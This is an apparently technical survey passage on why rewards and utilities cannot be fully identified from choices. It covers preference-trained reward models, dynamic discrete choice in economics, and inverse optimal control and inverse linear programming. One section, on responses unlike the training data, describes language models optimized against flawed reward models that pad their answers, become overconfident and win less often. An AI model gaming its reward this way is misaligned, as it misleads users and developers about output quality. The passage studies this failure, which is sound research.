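Training on ratings can determine the offset. If $e_j$ is the difference between the score and the rating of the $j$-th of $n$ responses to a prompt, and $\bar e$ is the average difference, then

$$\frac1n\sum_j e_j^2=\frac1n\sum_j(e_j-\bar e)^2+\bar e^{\,2}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the scores changes the second term but not the first. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared models trained under three otherwise matched conditions: with the correct average rating for each prompt, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and without the second term. They trained models of two sizes on 5,239 prompts, five times for each condition, and tested them on 1,123 other prompts.

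| Model size (parameters) | Gain in average rating over shuffled averages | Gain over no second term | Pair accuracy, correct averages | Pair accuracy, no second term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 0.122 | 0.095 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | 0.111 | 0.118 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

The models without the second term were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt, but selected worse responses overall. A developer who chose a model by pair accuracy, the usual benchmark, would have chosen the wrong one for this task.

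Thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. For five of the six original models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46–60% of the responses in HelpSteer2, a later dataset. But better selection may not always lead to a better language model. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found no difference between models fine-tuned on data selected with raw scores and those fine-tuned on data selected with adjusted scores.

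Preference data can also leave scores undetermined within a single prompt. If the reward model can give each response any score, the data determine the scores only up to one constant for each group of responses linked by comparisons, either directly or through other responses. For example, if people prefer response A to B and C to D, but never compare across the two pairs, we don't know whether A or C is best. Comparing one response from each pair, often enough to measure the preference probability, would link the two groups. The per-prompt constant arises because ordinary preference datasets don't compare responses to different prompts.

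### Scale and noise

The Bradley-Terry loss detects doubling only because the model fixes the amount of noise in people's choices, much as an observer of noisy behavior must know $\beta$ to detect it. In the normal model of *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, where each response has an average reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, people prefer the first of two responses with probability

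$$F\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Multiplying every $r$ and $s$ by the same positive number changes nothing. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives a probability of 0.76, and so does a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2.

The scale matters when the policy has a KL penalty, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. In the earlier example, scores of 4 and 2 would raise the probability of the better response from 0.40 to 0.65. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

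The two fixed thresholds described earlier, called anchors, remove this ambiguity. If a response exceeds thresholds $\tau_1<\tau_2$ with probabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, and $z_k=F^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so in principle they also determine the per-prompt constant. But preference datasets rarely contain such judgments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* instead derives them from the scores of another reward model or a language model judge, and sets the thresholds at two quantiles of those scores. The method improved results on four datasets in which people often disagreed. But if the other reward model learned only from pairs, its per-prompt constants are arbitrary, and the judgments derived from its scores will depend on them.

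Knowing how strong each preference is does not fix the reward's level either. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength can determine utility up to a linear transformation. But if each comparison is between responses to the same prompt $x$, adding a term $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to the reward leaves all the strengths unchanged.

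### People who want different things

A reward model usually learns a single score from the choices of many people. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that choices between two responses cannot identify the different types of people who made them, and that identifying these types requires rankings of at least three responses.

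Two populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise comparisons. In one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In the other, all six rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly in both populations, so a Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. But B is a compromise that nobody in the first population ranks last, whereas a third of the second population ranks it last. Asking people to choose the best of the three would distinguish the populations, because nobody in the first would choose B and a third of the second would.

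Linking each person's answers would also distinguish the two populations in this example. Everyone in the first population who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the second population only a third of those who prefer A to B do. A dataset without annotator identities lacks this information.

### Responses unlike the training data

Suppose that in every training pair, the more helpful response is also the longer one. A reward model that measures helpfulness and one that measures length may then predict people's choices equally well. A language model trained to maximize the second will learn to pad its responses, and the two reward models will score those padded responses differently. Optimization thus produces responses whose reward the training data did not determine, so a reward model with low training error can still lead to a large loss of true reward.

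Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found early evidence in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that perform similarly on familiar data can give very different rewards once a language model has been optimized against one of them. Improving a response's reward under one model did not improve it under another trained on the same data. Averaging or otherwise combining several reward models helped, especially if they came from separate pretraining runs and not just separate fine-tuning runs, but it did not eliminate the problem because all the models shared some errors. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. Later work, which *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews, reduced the computation such combinations need by sharing most of the network or averaging the models' parameters.

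DPO's implicit reward has a similar weakness. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at each step, to look for summaries with a high implicit reward. With five candidates, the summaries beat the human-preferred ones 10–15% more often than without search, but when the search kept more candidates, the summaries became much longer and won less often.

*Reward Bias Substitution* shows that correcting one known flaw can expose another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model, with and without a penalty for long responses. Without the penalty, the language model's accuracy and expressed confidence stayed near their original levels. With it, responses became shorter as intended, but also more confident, and the language model answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice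 questions did not change. The experiment used only one language model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot, in general, show whether the correction worked. The test may give the same results whether the correction removed the flaw, shifted the pressure to another flaw or lowered the true reward, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. The correction's success depends on how the reward model scores the responses that a policy will produce after optimization, which may be very different from those in the set. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing at least two different reference models against the corrected reward and measuring changes in correctness, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections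 they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it worked.

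## How do economists identify utilities from sequences of choices?

Economists model sequential decisions with dynamic discrete choice models, which are mathematically almost the same as the models used in inverse reinforcement learning. They call the reward a utility or a payoff. Chatbot developers can often ignore the undetermined part of a reward because they only want a good policy for the prompts they already have, but it can matter a great deal to economists, who usually want to predict how people or firms would respond to a new tax, price or regulation.

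### Replacing bus engines

John Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987) is the classic example. Rust studied Harold Zurcher, who managed city bus maintenance in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. In Rust's model, the state is the engine's mileage since the last replacement. Operating costs grow with mileage, while replacing the engine costs a large sum but resets the mileage to zero.

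If mileage were all that mattered, an optimal manager would always make the same choice at the same mileage. Real managers don't, and a model that gives their actual choices zero probability cannot be fitted to data. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the two fields, that economists avoid this problem by assuming the manager also sees something the researcher does not, such as a mechanic's report of a strange noise. Each action $a$ then has a utility of $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a private shock drawn anew each month. The manager always takes the best action, the one with the largest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, but the choices look random to anyone who cannot see the shocks.

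### Why shocks and entropy give the same formula

Rust assumed that the shocks follow an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. Its useful property is that the largest of several independent Gumbel variables is again a Gumbel variable. If the total for action $a$ has the distribution function $\exp(-e^{-(x-Q_a)})$, the probability that every total is below $x$ is

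$$\prod_a \exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-Q_a)}\big)=\exp\!\Big(-e^{-\left(x-\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}\right)}\Big).$$

The best total therefore has the same distribution as each individual total, shifted to $\log\sum_a e^{Q_a}$. Its mean is the soft value $V_{\text{soft}}$ of a maximum-causal-entropy agent with $\lambda=1$, plus a constant that is zero if the shocks average zero. Action $a$ is best with probability $e^{Q_a}/\sum_{a'}e^{Q_{a'}}$, which is also the maximum-causal-entropy policy.

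The entropy bonus also has a counterpart in the economists' model, the average shock of the chosen actions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that an action's shock averages $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ on the occasions when the agent chooses it. If a manager replaces engines of a certain mileage only 5% of the time, the shock in favor of replacement averages 3.0 on those occasions, because it takes a large shock to make replacement the best choice. Averaging $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over all the agent's choices gives the entropy of the policy, so the agent gains as much from its shocks, on average, as a maximum-causal-entropy agent gains from its bonus. Kang also proves that the two models produce the same distribution of states and actions, so they can't be told apart with any amount of data on states and actions.

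### From choice probabilities to utilities

Rust estimated the costs by trial and error. For each candidate set of costs, a computer solved the manager's whole planning problem and checked how well the solution fitted the data. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a shortcut in 1993. With extreme-value shocks of standard size (the equivalent of $\beta=1$), the difference in value between two actions is the logarithm of the ratio of their choice frequencies, just as it is for a Boltzmann-rational agent. For other known shock distributions, the difference is a different function of the choice frequencies.

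Getting from values to utilities requires one more piece of information. Suppose the researcher knows the utility of one action $J$, the anchor action, in every state. The value of a state then satisfies

$$V(s)=r(s,J)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,J]-\log\pi(J\mid s).$$

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, so the researcher can solve it for $V$ without solving a planning problem. Using this $V$ as the value function in Cao and colleagues' formula then gives the other utilities. Rawat and Rust note that this method is statistically less efficient than Rust's because errors in the estimated frequencies carry over into the utilities.

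Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar showed in 2002 that the anchor is indispensable. Even if the researcher knows the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the transition law, any utilities for action $J$ are compatible with the data, and each choice of them determines the utilities of all other actions. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write this as a formula. If $r_a$ lists the utilities of action $a$ in all states, then

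$$r_a=(I-\gamma P_a)(I-\gamma P_J)^{-1}\,r_J+b_a,$$

where the researcher can compute $b_a$ from the choice frequencies and transition probabilities. The vector $r_J$ contains one free number per state, the same freedom that Cao and colleagues describe in terms of the value function.

### Is the outside option worth zero?

To identify utilities, economists usually assume that an outside option, such as not buying or not operating, has a utility of zero in every state. This assumption is harmless in a one-off choice, because only differences between utilities affect what people do. But in a sequence of choices, it implies that the outside option's utility is the same in every state, which may be false.

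The two rooms can illustrate this if room 0 represents being outside a market and room 1 represents being in it, so that switching rooms means entering or leaving. Suppose staying outside pays 0 and entering costs 6. A firm that remains in the market earns 1.5 per period minus a fixed cost of 0.5, and a firm that leaves sells its equipment for a scrap value of 5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and shocks of standard size, a firm outside the market enters 42% of the time, and a firm inside leaves 16% of the time.

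A researcher who sees only these frequencies might assume that being out of the market next period pays zero, whether the firm stays out or leaves. The equation for $V$ then gives $V(0)=-\log 0.58+0.9\,V(0)$, so $V(0)=5.4$, and $V(1)=-\log 0.16+0.9\times 5.4=6.7$. The researcher would estimate an entry cost of 1.5 and a profit of 0.5 per period. These estimates fit the data perfectly, but the true entry cost is four times as large and the true profit is twice as large.

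More generally, if the researcher assumes a scrap value of $k$, the estimated entry cost is $1.5+0.9k$ and the estimated profit is $0.5+0.1k$. A firm that can sell its equipment for more is more willing to enter and to leave, so the entry cost and profit must both be higher to explain the same behavior. *Identification and counterfactuals in dynamic models of market entry and exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2014) shows that researchers cannot use the standard datasets on entry and exit to separate the fixed cost, the entry cost and the scrap value.

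Researchers typically set one of the three to zero because data on entry costs and scrap values are extremely rare. Where such data exist, they do not support the practice. Kalouptsidi and colleagues cite a study of shipping that used the prices of new ships and ships sold for demolition, and found that entry costs and scrap values varied dramatically with the state of the market.

### Which predictions survive?

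Some predictions are still correct under a wrong normalization. The table compares the true payoffs with the estimates of two researchers. The first sets the scrap value to zero, while the second knows that the firm earns 1.5 before fixed costs and sets the fixed cost to zero. Each pair of percentages gives the entry rate of firms outside the market and the voluntary exit rate of firms inside it.

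| | True payoffs | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry cost, scrap value, profit | 6, 5, 1 | 1.5, 0, 0.5 | 10.5, 10, 1.5 |
| Current behavior | 42%, 16% | 42%, 16% | 42%, 16% |
| Subsidy of 1 for each entry | 52%, 25% | 52%, 25% | 52%, 25% |
| Entry cost cut by a third | 62%, 38% | 47%, 20% | 77%, 58% |
| Firms that remain have a 20% chance of being forced out | 24%, 54% | 37%, 22% | 19%, 78% |

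All three models give the same predictions for the flat subsidy, because their payoffs differ only by potential shaping and adding 1 to the payoff for entering doesn't change that difference. Cutting the entry cost by a third does change it, because the cut raises that payoff by 2 when the entry cost is 6, by 0.5 when it is 1.5, and by 3.5 when it is 10.5. With the fixed cost set to zero, the cut lowers the entry cost to 7 while the scrap value stays at 10, so the model predicts that firms will enter just to sell their equipment again. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same kind of error in a larger numerical example, where setting fixed costs to zero exaggerates the effect of such a subsidy on turnover. When they set scrap values to zero instead, some predictions have the wrong sign.

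In the last row, the transition law changes. A firm that is forced out gets no scrap value, so a firm whose equipment is worth 5 has much more to lose than one whose equipment is worth nothing. The researcher who assumed a scrap value of zero predicts that 22% of firms will leave before they are forced out, but 54% will.

Earlier work had already established this contrast between adding a known amount to payoffs and changing the transition law. According to Kalouptsidi and colleagues, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found it for models of a single firm, and Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) extended it to choices among more than two actions, environments that change over time, and data that cover only a short period. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions for almost any change to the model:

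- Removing an action leads to behavior that the data can predict, at least if it does not also remove states.
- Giving one group the payoffs of another, for example by assuming that entry costs are the same in two markets, generally does not.
- Any change to payoffs other than adding known amounts leads to predictable behavior only under restrictive conditions, which the researcher can check against the transition probabilities.

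Economists can sometimes predict how an agent will behave after a change without being able to predict its welfare. For example, suppose all payoffs double for an agent that ignores the future. Its old choices reveal the differences between payoffs, which are enough to predict its new choices. Calculating its gain also requires the level of the payoffs, which its old choices don't reveal.

An application to US farmland shows that these distinctions affect real estimates. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model assumed that some switching costs were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues estimated these costs by using farmland resale prices to measure the value of each state, and they rejected that assumption. Their test relies on its own assumptions about the land market. Both versions of the model predict the same long-run response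 of land use to crop returns, but they predict opposite responses to an increase in the cost of replanting crops, which is similar to a fertilizer tax.

Researchers can respond by assuming more about the payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that if researchers correctly assume a payoff formula with few parameters, they can use the data to predict the effects of most changes in market volatility that economists have studied. A more cautious response is to report a range, as Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and others do in later work on partial identification. If we know only that the scrap value is between 0 and 10, we can predict only that cutting the entry cost by a third would lead to an entry rate between 47% and 77%.

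### What if the discount factor is unknown?

So far we have assumed that the researcher knows how much the firm cares about the future, but choices alone do not reveal this either. Magnac and Thesmar proved that for any discount factor $0 \le \gamma < 1$, some utilities fit the data perfectly. In the market example with a scrap value of zero, the estimated entry cost is $0.33+1.30\gamma$ and the estimated profit is $1.67-1.30\gamma$. A firm that ignores the future, pays 0.33 to enter and earns 1.67 per period therefore behaves exactly like one with a discount factor of 0.9 that pays 1.5 and earns 0.5. Researchers often just assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

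Outside information about utilities can identify the discount factor. If the scrap value really is zero and the firm's accounts show an entry cost of 1.5, the discount factor must be 0.9. If they show an entry cost of 6, no discount factor below 1 fits, so some part of the model must be wrong. Learning that the entry cost and the profit add up to 2 would not help, because they add up to 2 for every discount factor.

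Researchers rarely know a utility outright, but they may know that it is the same in two situations with different futures, which is called an exclusion restriction. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) gives an example from US prescription drug insurance. In the data it describes, patients paid 25% of the cost of their drugs while their total spending for the year was between \$275 and \$2,510, and the full cost from there up to \$5,726. Filling a prescription costs a patient the same at \$1,000 of total spending as at \$2,400, and presumably does as much good. A patient who ignores the future will therefore behave the same way at both levels, but one who plans ahead will start to economize near \$2,510.

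To turn this into an equation, let the anchor action $J$ have a utility of zero and suppose that action $a$ has the same utility in states $s_1$ and $s_2$. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_1)}{\pi(J\mid s_1)}-\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s_2)}{\pi(J\mid s_2)}=\gamma\,\big[D(s_1)-D(s_2)\big],$$

where $D(s)=\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,a]-\mathbb{E}[V(S')\mid s,J]$ is the difference that choosing $a$ instead of $J$ makes to the value of the next state. The data give the left-hand side. The right-hand side depends on $\gamma$ twice, because $V$ is also calculated with it, so the equation can have several solutions. A small response may come from an agent that cares little about a large difference in the future, or from one that cares a lot about a small difference. In one of Abbring and Daljord's numerical examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 fit the same choices equally well.

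Abbring and Daljord prove that, under mild conditions, an exclusion restriction leaves only finitely many candidate values of $\gamma$ below any fixed limit less than 1. They also show that the equation is linear in $\gamma$ if taking the anchor action next period erases the effect of the current choice on everything that follows. Engine replacement has this property, since replacing the engine next month resets the mileage whether or not the manager also replaces it now. In such cases, the equation has at most one solution as long as the two states differ in what the next period offers.

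Magnac and Thesmar had obtained a unique answer without this property by assuming instead that two states have the same "current value", which compares taking $a$ now and $J$ next period with taking $J$ both times, and includes everything that follows. Abbring and Daljord object that this assumption is hard to interpret or check in practice, and that applied researchers have often cited the result as if it were about immediate utility.

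People who give extra weight to the present have two discount parameters, one for any delay and one for each further period. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions. All of these results also assume that the distribution of shocks is known. Abbring and Daljord report Norets and Tang's finding that the data are compatible with every discount factor if this distribution can be almost anything.

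### What each field assumes, and why

Economists and machine-learning researchers use the same equations for different purposes. Rawat and Rust say the main aim of dynamic discrete choice is to predict the effects of policies, including untried ones. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, so there is little historical evidence on what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

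Inverse reinforcement learning is more often used to build a system that acts well. Researchers at Google inferred a reward with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and used it to improve the routes that Google Maps recommends. Such a system can succeed even if its reward is wrong in the economist's sense, as long as that reward leads to good routes on the existing roads. Predicting the effect of a toll is harder, and *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* points out that it also requires a model of congestion, since each driver's choice affects the others.

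These aims help explain the assumptions. Economists treat people as fully rational and attribute the randomness to unobserved circumstances. They usually assume that people have correct beliefs about the transition law, and they often choose simple utility formulas with meaningful parameters, such as the cost of a new engine. Machine-learning researchers attribute the randomness to a preference for varied behavior, which Rawat and Rust find hard to justify as a description of people. They use flexible rewards that can handle images or text. Both approaches still need an anchor, and Rawat and Rust call the assumption of a known anchor utility "far from innocuous".

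Some recent work combines flexible methods from machine learning with economists' practice of fixing the utility of one option. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people who read fiction in installments. The study uses a neural network to represent the text of each chapter and sets a reader's utility to zero after they stop for good. This assumption is more plausible than assuming a scrap value of zero, because a reader who quits has nothing to sell.

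*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) generalizes the anchor from the utility of one action to the average utility in each state under a reference policy. An outside option worth zero is the special case where that policy always takes the outside option. The general version is useful if the researcher has a separate dataset that records the rewards of people following the reference policy, because the researcher can then estimate the average from that data.

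They also prove that a researcher can answer some questions without an anchor. Using $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ as the reward changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the differences in return between policies are correct. In the market example, entering and remaining forever returns $-6+0.9\times 10=3$ under the true payoffs, not counting the shocks, and staying out forever returns 0. With the log-probabilities as payoffs, the returns are −2.42 and −5.42, and the difference is again 3. A researcher can therefore calculate this difference from the firm's choice frequencies without knowing the entry cost or the scrap value.

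In practice, researchers must estimate the frequencies and transition probabilities, and flexible machine-learning estimates tend to have errors that bias the final answer. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that removes the leading part of this bias. If the initial estimates are accurate enough and every action has a probability well above zero, the corrected estimates have the smallest variance achievable in large samples and valid confidence intervals, which account only for sampling error. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that comparisons between policies are generally not identified under a different discount factor or transition law without further restrictions on the reward.

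## What do control theory and operations research recover from optimal decisions?

The agents discussed so far choose from a short list of actions, such as keeping or replacing an engine. Control engineers study agents that choose an amount, such as how hard to brake. A small change in what such an agent wants usually produces a small change in what it does, so even an agent that never makes mistakes can reveal how much it cares about one thing relative to another. Control theory and operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources) usually describe agents as minimizing a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed.

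### Kalman's question

In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Kalman posed the problem of finding all the costs that a given control law minimizes. A year earlier, in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control* (1963), Bellman and Kalaba had posed a similar problem for general policies and solved it in some simple cases.

Kalman studied what engineers call the linear-quadratic regulator, in which the state changes linearly and the cost is quadratic. Suppose a machine has drifted a distance $x$ from its target. At each step a controller applies a correction $u$, so that $x'=x+u$, and pays $q\,x^2+u^2$, with no discounting. If the lowest achievable total cost from $x$ is $p\,x^2$, then

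$$p\,x^2=\min_u\big[q\,x^2+u^2+p\,(x+u)^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $u$ to zero gives $u=-kx$ with $k=p/(1+p)$. Substituting this back gives $p=q+p/(1+p)$, which is the Riccati equation for this system. For $q=1$, this gives $p=1.618$ and $k=0.618$, so the controller removes 61.8% of the deviation at each step.

An observer who sees $k$ can solve the same equations in the other direction. They give $p=k/(1-k)$ and therefore

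$$q=\frac{k^2}{1-k}.$$

A gain of 0.618 gives $q=1$, a gain of 0.5 gives $q=0.5$, and a gain of 0.9 gives $q=8.1$. If the cost of the correction is $r\,u^2$ instead of $u^2$, the formula gives $q/r$, so the observer can identify only the ratio of the two cost weights. The ratio is enough to predict the controller's behavior in a different system. For example, if deviations grew by 20% per step on their own, a controller with a ratio of 1 would use a gain of 0.79.

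Much of this precision comes from the assumed form of the cost. The law $u=-0.618x$ also minimizes $(u+0.618x)^2$, which penalizes any departure from the observed action, much as the move reward favors that action. Analysts usually rule out such costs by forbidding products of state and control. In a report for NASA, *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) warn that without restrictions even an unstable system is optimal for some cost. The quadratic form is also an assumption. They cite Sherman's 1958 result that, for Gaussian signals, a predictor that minimizes the mean squared error also minimizes every other symmetric criterion that increases with the size of the error.

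### Which laws are optimal at all?

For continuous time and a single control, Kalman's answer uses the return difference, a quantity from classical engineering. To find it, one cuts the feedback loop, sends in a sine wave of size 1 and frequency $\omega$, and subtracts the signal that comes back. For a system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ with the law $u=-Kx$, the return difference is $1+K(i\omega I-A)^{-1}B$. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when the return difference has a size of at least 1 at every frequency. In practical terms, feedback must reduce the effect of variations in the system's components.

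Consider a cart on a track with position $x$ and speed $v$, whose acceleration is $u=-k_1x-k_2v$. The squared size of the return difference is

$$1+\frac{k_2^2-2k_1}{\omega^2}+\frac{k_1^2}{\omega^4},$$

which is at least 1 at every frequency exactly when $k_2^2\ge 2k_1$. Any positive gains bring the cart to rest at the target, but with $k_1=k_2=1$ it brakes too weakly and overshoots too far for any of these costs to explain. Kalman's model therefore makes a testable claim about behavior, whereas an unrestricted reward on states and actions can rationalize any policy.

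The criterion is different in discrete time. The optimal gain of 0.618 has a return difference of only 0.69 for a signal that changes sign at every step. *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems* gives a discrete-time criterion for systems with one control.

### More costs than gains

Now let the cart move in discrete steps, with $x'=x+v$ and $v'=v+u$. A general quadratic cost without products of state and control is

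$$q_1x^2+2q_{12}\,xv+q_2v^2+r\,u^2.$$

The cost has four unknown numbers, but the observer sees only two gains. Fixing the scale by setting $r=1$ leaves three unknowns, so at least one remains undetermined.

The costs $x^2+v^2+u^2$ and $(x+v)^2+v^2+u^2$ illustrate this. Both lead to gains of 0.422 on position and 1.244 on speed. Since $x+v$ is the cart's next position, the first cost penalizes the position at the start of each step and the second penalizes it at the end, so the totals differ only by the square of the starting position. Up to sign, this change is potential shaping with $\Phi=x^2$ and no discounting. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) gives the continuous-time counterpart, where the added term is the rate of change of a function of the state. With $r=1$, the two gains determine $q_1$ and the difference $q_2-q_{12}$, but not $q_{12}$ itself. An observer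 who knows that $q_{12}=0$ can recover the whole cost.

In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) prove a general version of this count for controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out the first action and then plan again. With $n$ state variables and $m$ controls, a linear law has $mn$ gains, so it can determine at most $mn$ cost parameters after the scale is fixed. A full cost matrix for the state has $n(n+1)/2$ independent entries, so recovering all of them requires at least $(n+1)/2$ controls, even if the observer knows the cost of the controls. Meeting this requirement does not guarantee a unique answer.

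### Does a deadline help?

If the cart's controller plans for an unlimited future, its two gains never change, so watching it for longer adds no information. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) concludes that the state cost is also not identifiable in general when controllers minimize their long-run average cost.

A deadline makes the gains change over time. Suppose the cost stops accumulating after a known final step. The last correction should be zero, since its effects come too late to matter. The one before it affects only the speed at the start of the last step, and the best choice is

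$$u=-\frac{q_{12}\,x+(q_{12}+q_2)\,v}{1+q_2}.$$

Under $x^2+v^2+u^2$, the controller halves the cart's speed regardless of its position. Under $(x+v)^2+v^2+u^2$, it also responds to the position, with a gain of 1/3, because this cost includes the position at the end of the last step. This single correction is enough to distinguish the two costs, whereas an endless record is not.

*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) gives sufficient conditions for a unique cost in problems with a finite time horizon. It also proves that its estimates are statistically consistent when the observations contain random errors that average zero. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) fixes the control cost at the identity matrix and shows that, under its assumptions on the system,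 the sequence of closed-loop movements uniquely determines the state cost.

The trajectories must also vary enough. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) considers a controller whose target and cost are both unknown. One of its sufficient conditions for the cart would require at least three trajectories whose states at each step do not lie on a line. Some targets cannot be recovered because they do not affect behavior, such as a target speed when the cost does not depend on speed.

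Recent work also drops the assumption that the observer knows the system. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) gives conditions under which noiseless trajectories determine the dynamics and the cost together. The test is whether any change to the cost satisfies the same linear equations as the true cost. If one does, and the true state cost penalizes every deviation, then adding a small amount of that change to the true cost gives another valid cost. The paper's "conditioning index" is positive only when no such change exists.

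### Finding every cost with matrix inequalities

With several states and controls, the system is $x'=Ax+Bu$, the cost is $x^{\top}Qx+u^{\top}Ru$ and the law is $u=-Kx$. The conditions for optimality become

$$(R+B^{\top}PB)K=B^{\top}PA,\qquad P=Q+A^{\top}P(A-BK),$$

a special case of the Riccati equation in *On Piecewise Quadratic Terminal Costs for MPC* (2026). A designer who knows the costs and wants the gains must solve nonlinear equations, because $K$ multiplies $P$. An observer who knows $K$ has an easier task, because the equations are linear in the unknowns $P$, $Q$ and $R$. The costs must also be non-negative for every state and positive for every nonzero control. These requirements are linear matrix inequalities, which standard software can handle.

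In *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues use this approach to calculate suitable costs. Earlier, in *A complete solution to the inverse problem of optimal control*, Fujii and Narazaki (1982) added a geometric condition to Kalman's and gave a procedure for finding every quadratic cost that a given control law minimizes. The solutions form a convex cone, like the rewards that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequality.

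### Inverse linear programming

In a linear program, a decision-maker minimizes a linear cost subject to linear constraints. Suppose a shopper buys $x_1$ portions of rice and $x_2$ of beans, and needs at least 4 units of energy and 6 of protein. Rice provides 1 unit of each per portion, while beans provide 1 of energy and 3 of protein:

$$x_1+x_2\ge 4,\qquad x_1+3x_2\ge 6,\qquad x_1,x_2\ge 0.$$

An observer sees the shopper buy 3 portions of rice and 1 of beans, which meets both needs exactly. The purchase is optimal exactly when the costs per portion are

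$$(c_1,c_2)=\lambda_1(1,1)+\lambda_2(1,3),\qquad \lambda_1,\lambda_2\ge 0.$$

Such costs work because multiplying the two needs by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ and adding them shows that every acceptable purchase must cost at least $4\lambda_1+6\lambda_2$, which is exactly what the observed one costs. The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are the coefficients of the active constraints, meaning those that hold with equality. They span a cone in which beans cost between one and three times as much as rice. In the drawing, an "o" marks costs that make the purchase optimal.

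```
cost of beans
  6 |  .  .  o  o  o  o  o
  5 |  .  .  o  o  o  o  .
  4 |  .  .  o  o  o  .  .
  3 |  .  o  o  o  .  .  .
  2 |  .  o  o  .  .  .  .
  1 |  .  o  .  .  .  .  .
  0 |  o  .  .  .  .  .  .
    +----------------------
       0  1  2  3  4  5  6   cost of rice
```

Above the cone, buying 6 portions of rice and no beans would be cheaper, and below it, buying 4 portions of beans and no rice would be. Unlike the cart's controller, the shopper does not respond to small changes in cost, so one purchase reveals only a range for the ratio. But a purchase of 1 portion of rice and 3 of beans would show that the two foods cost the same, because only the energy constraint would be active.

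### The cost nearest to a prior guess

Analysts in operations research often have an estimate of the costs before they see any decisions. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, start from such an estimate $c$ and look for the nearest cost $d$ that makes the observed solution $x_0$ optimal:

$$\min_d\ \lVert d-c\rVert\quad\text{such that } x_0 \text{ is optimal for } d.$$

If the analyst guesses costs of 1 for rice and 2 for beans, the guess already explains the purchase, so the method leaves it unchanged. A guess of $(1,4)$ lies outside the cone. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest valid cost is $(1.33,4)$. If the analyst is confident about rice and weights changes to its cost ten times as heavily, the nearest is $(1,3)$. Both answers lie on the edge of the cone, where buying only rice would be equally good. The observed purchase is optimal under every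 cost in the cone, so the prior guess determines which one the method chooses.

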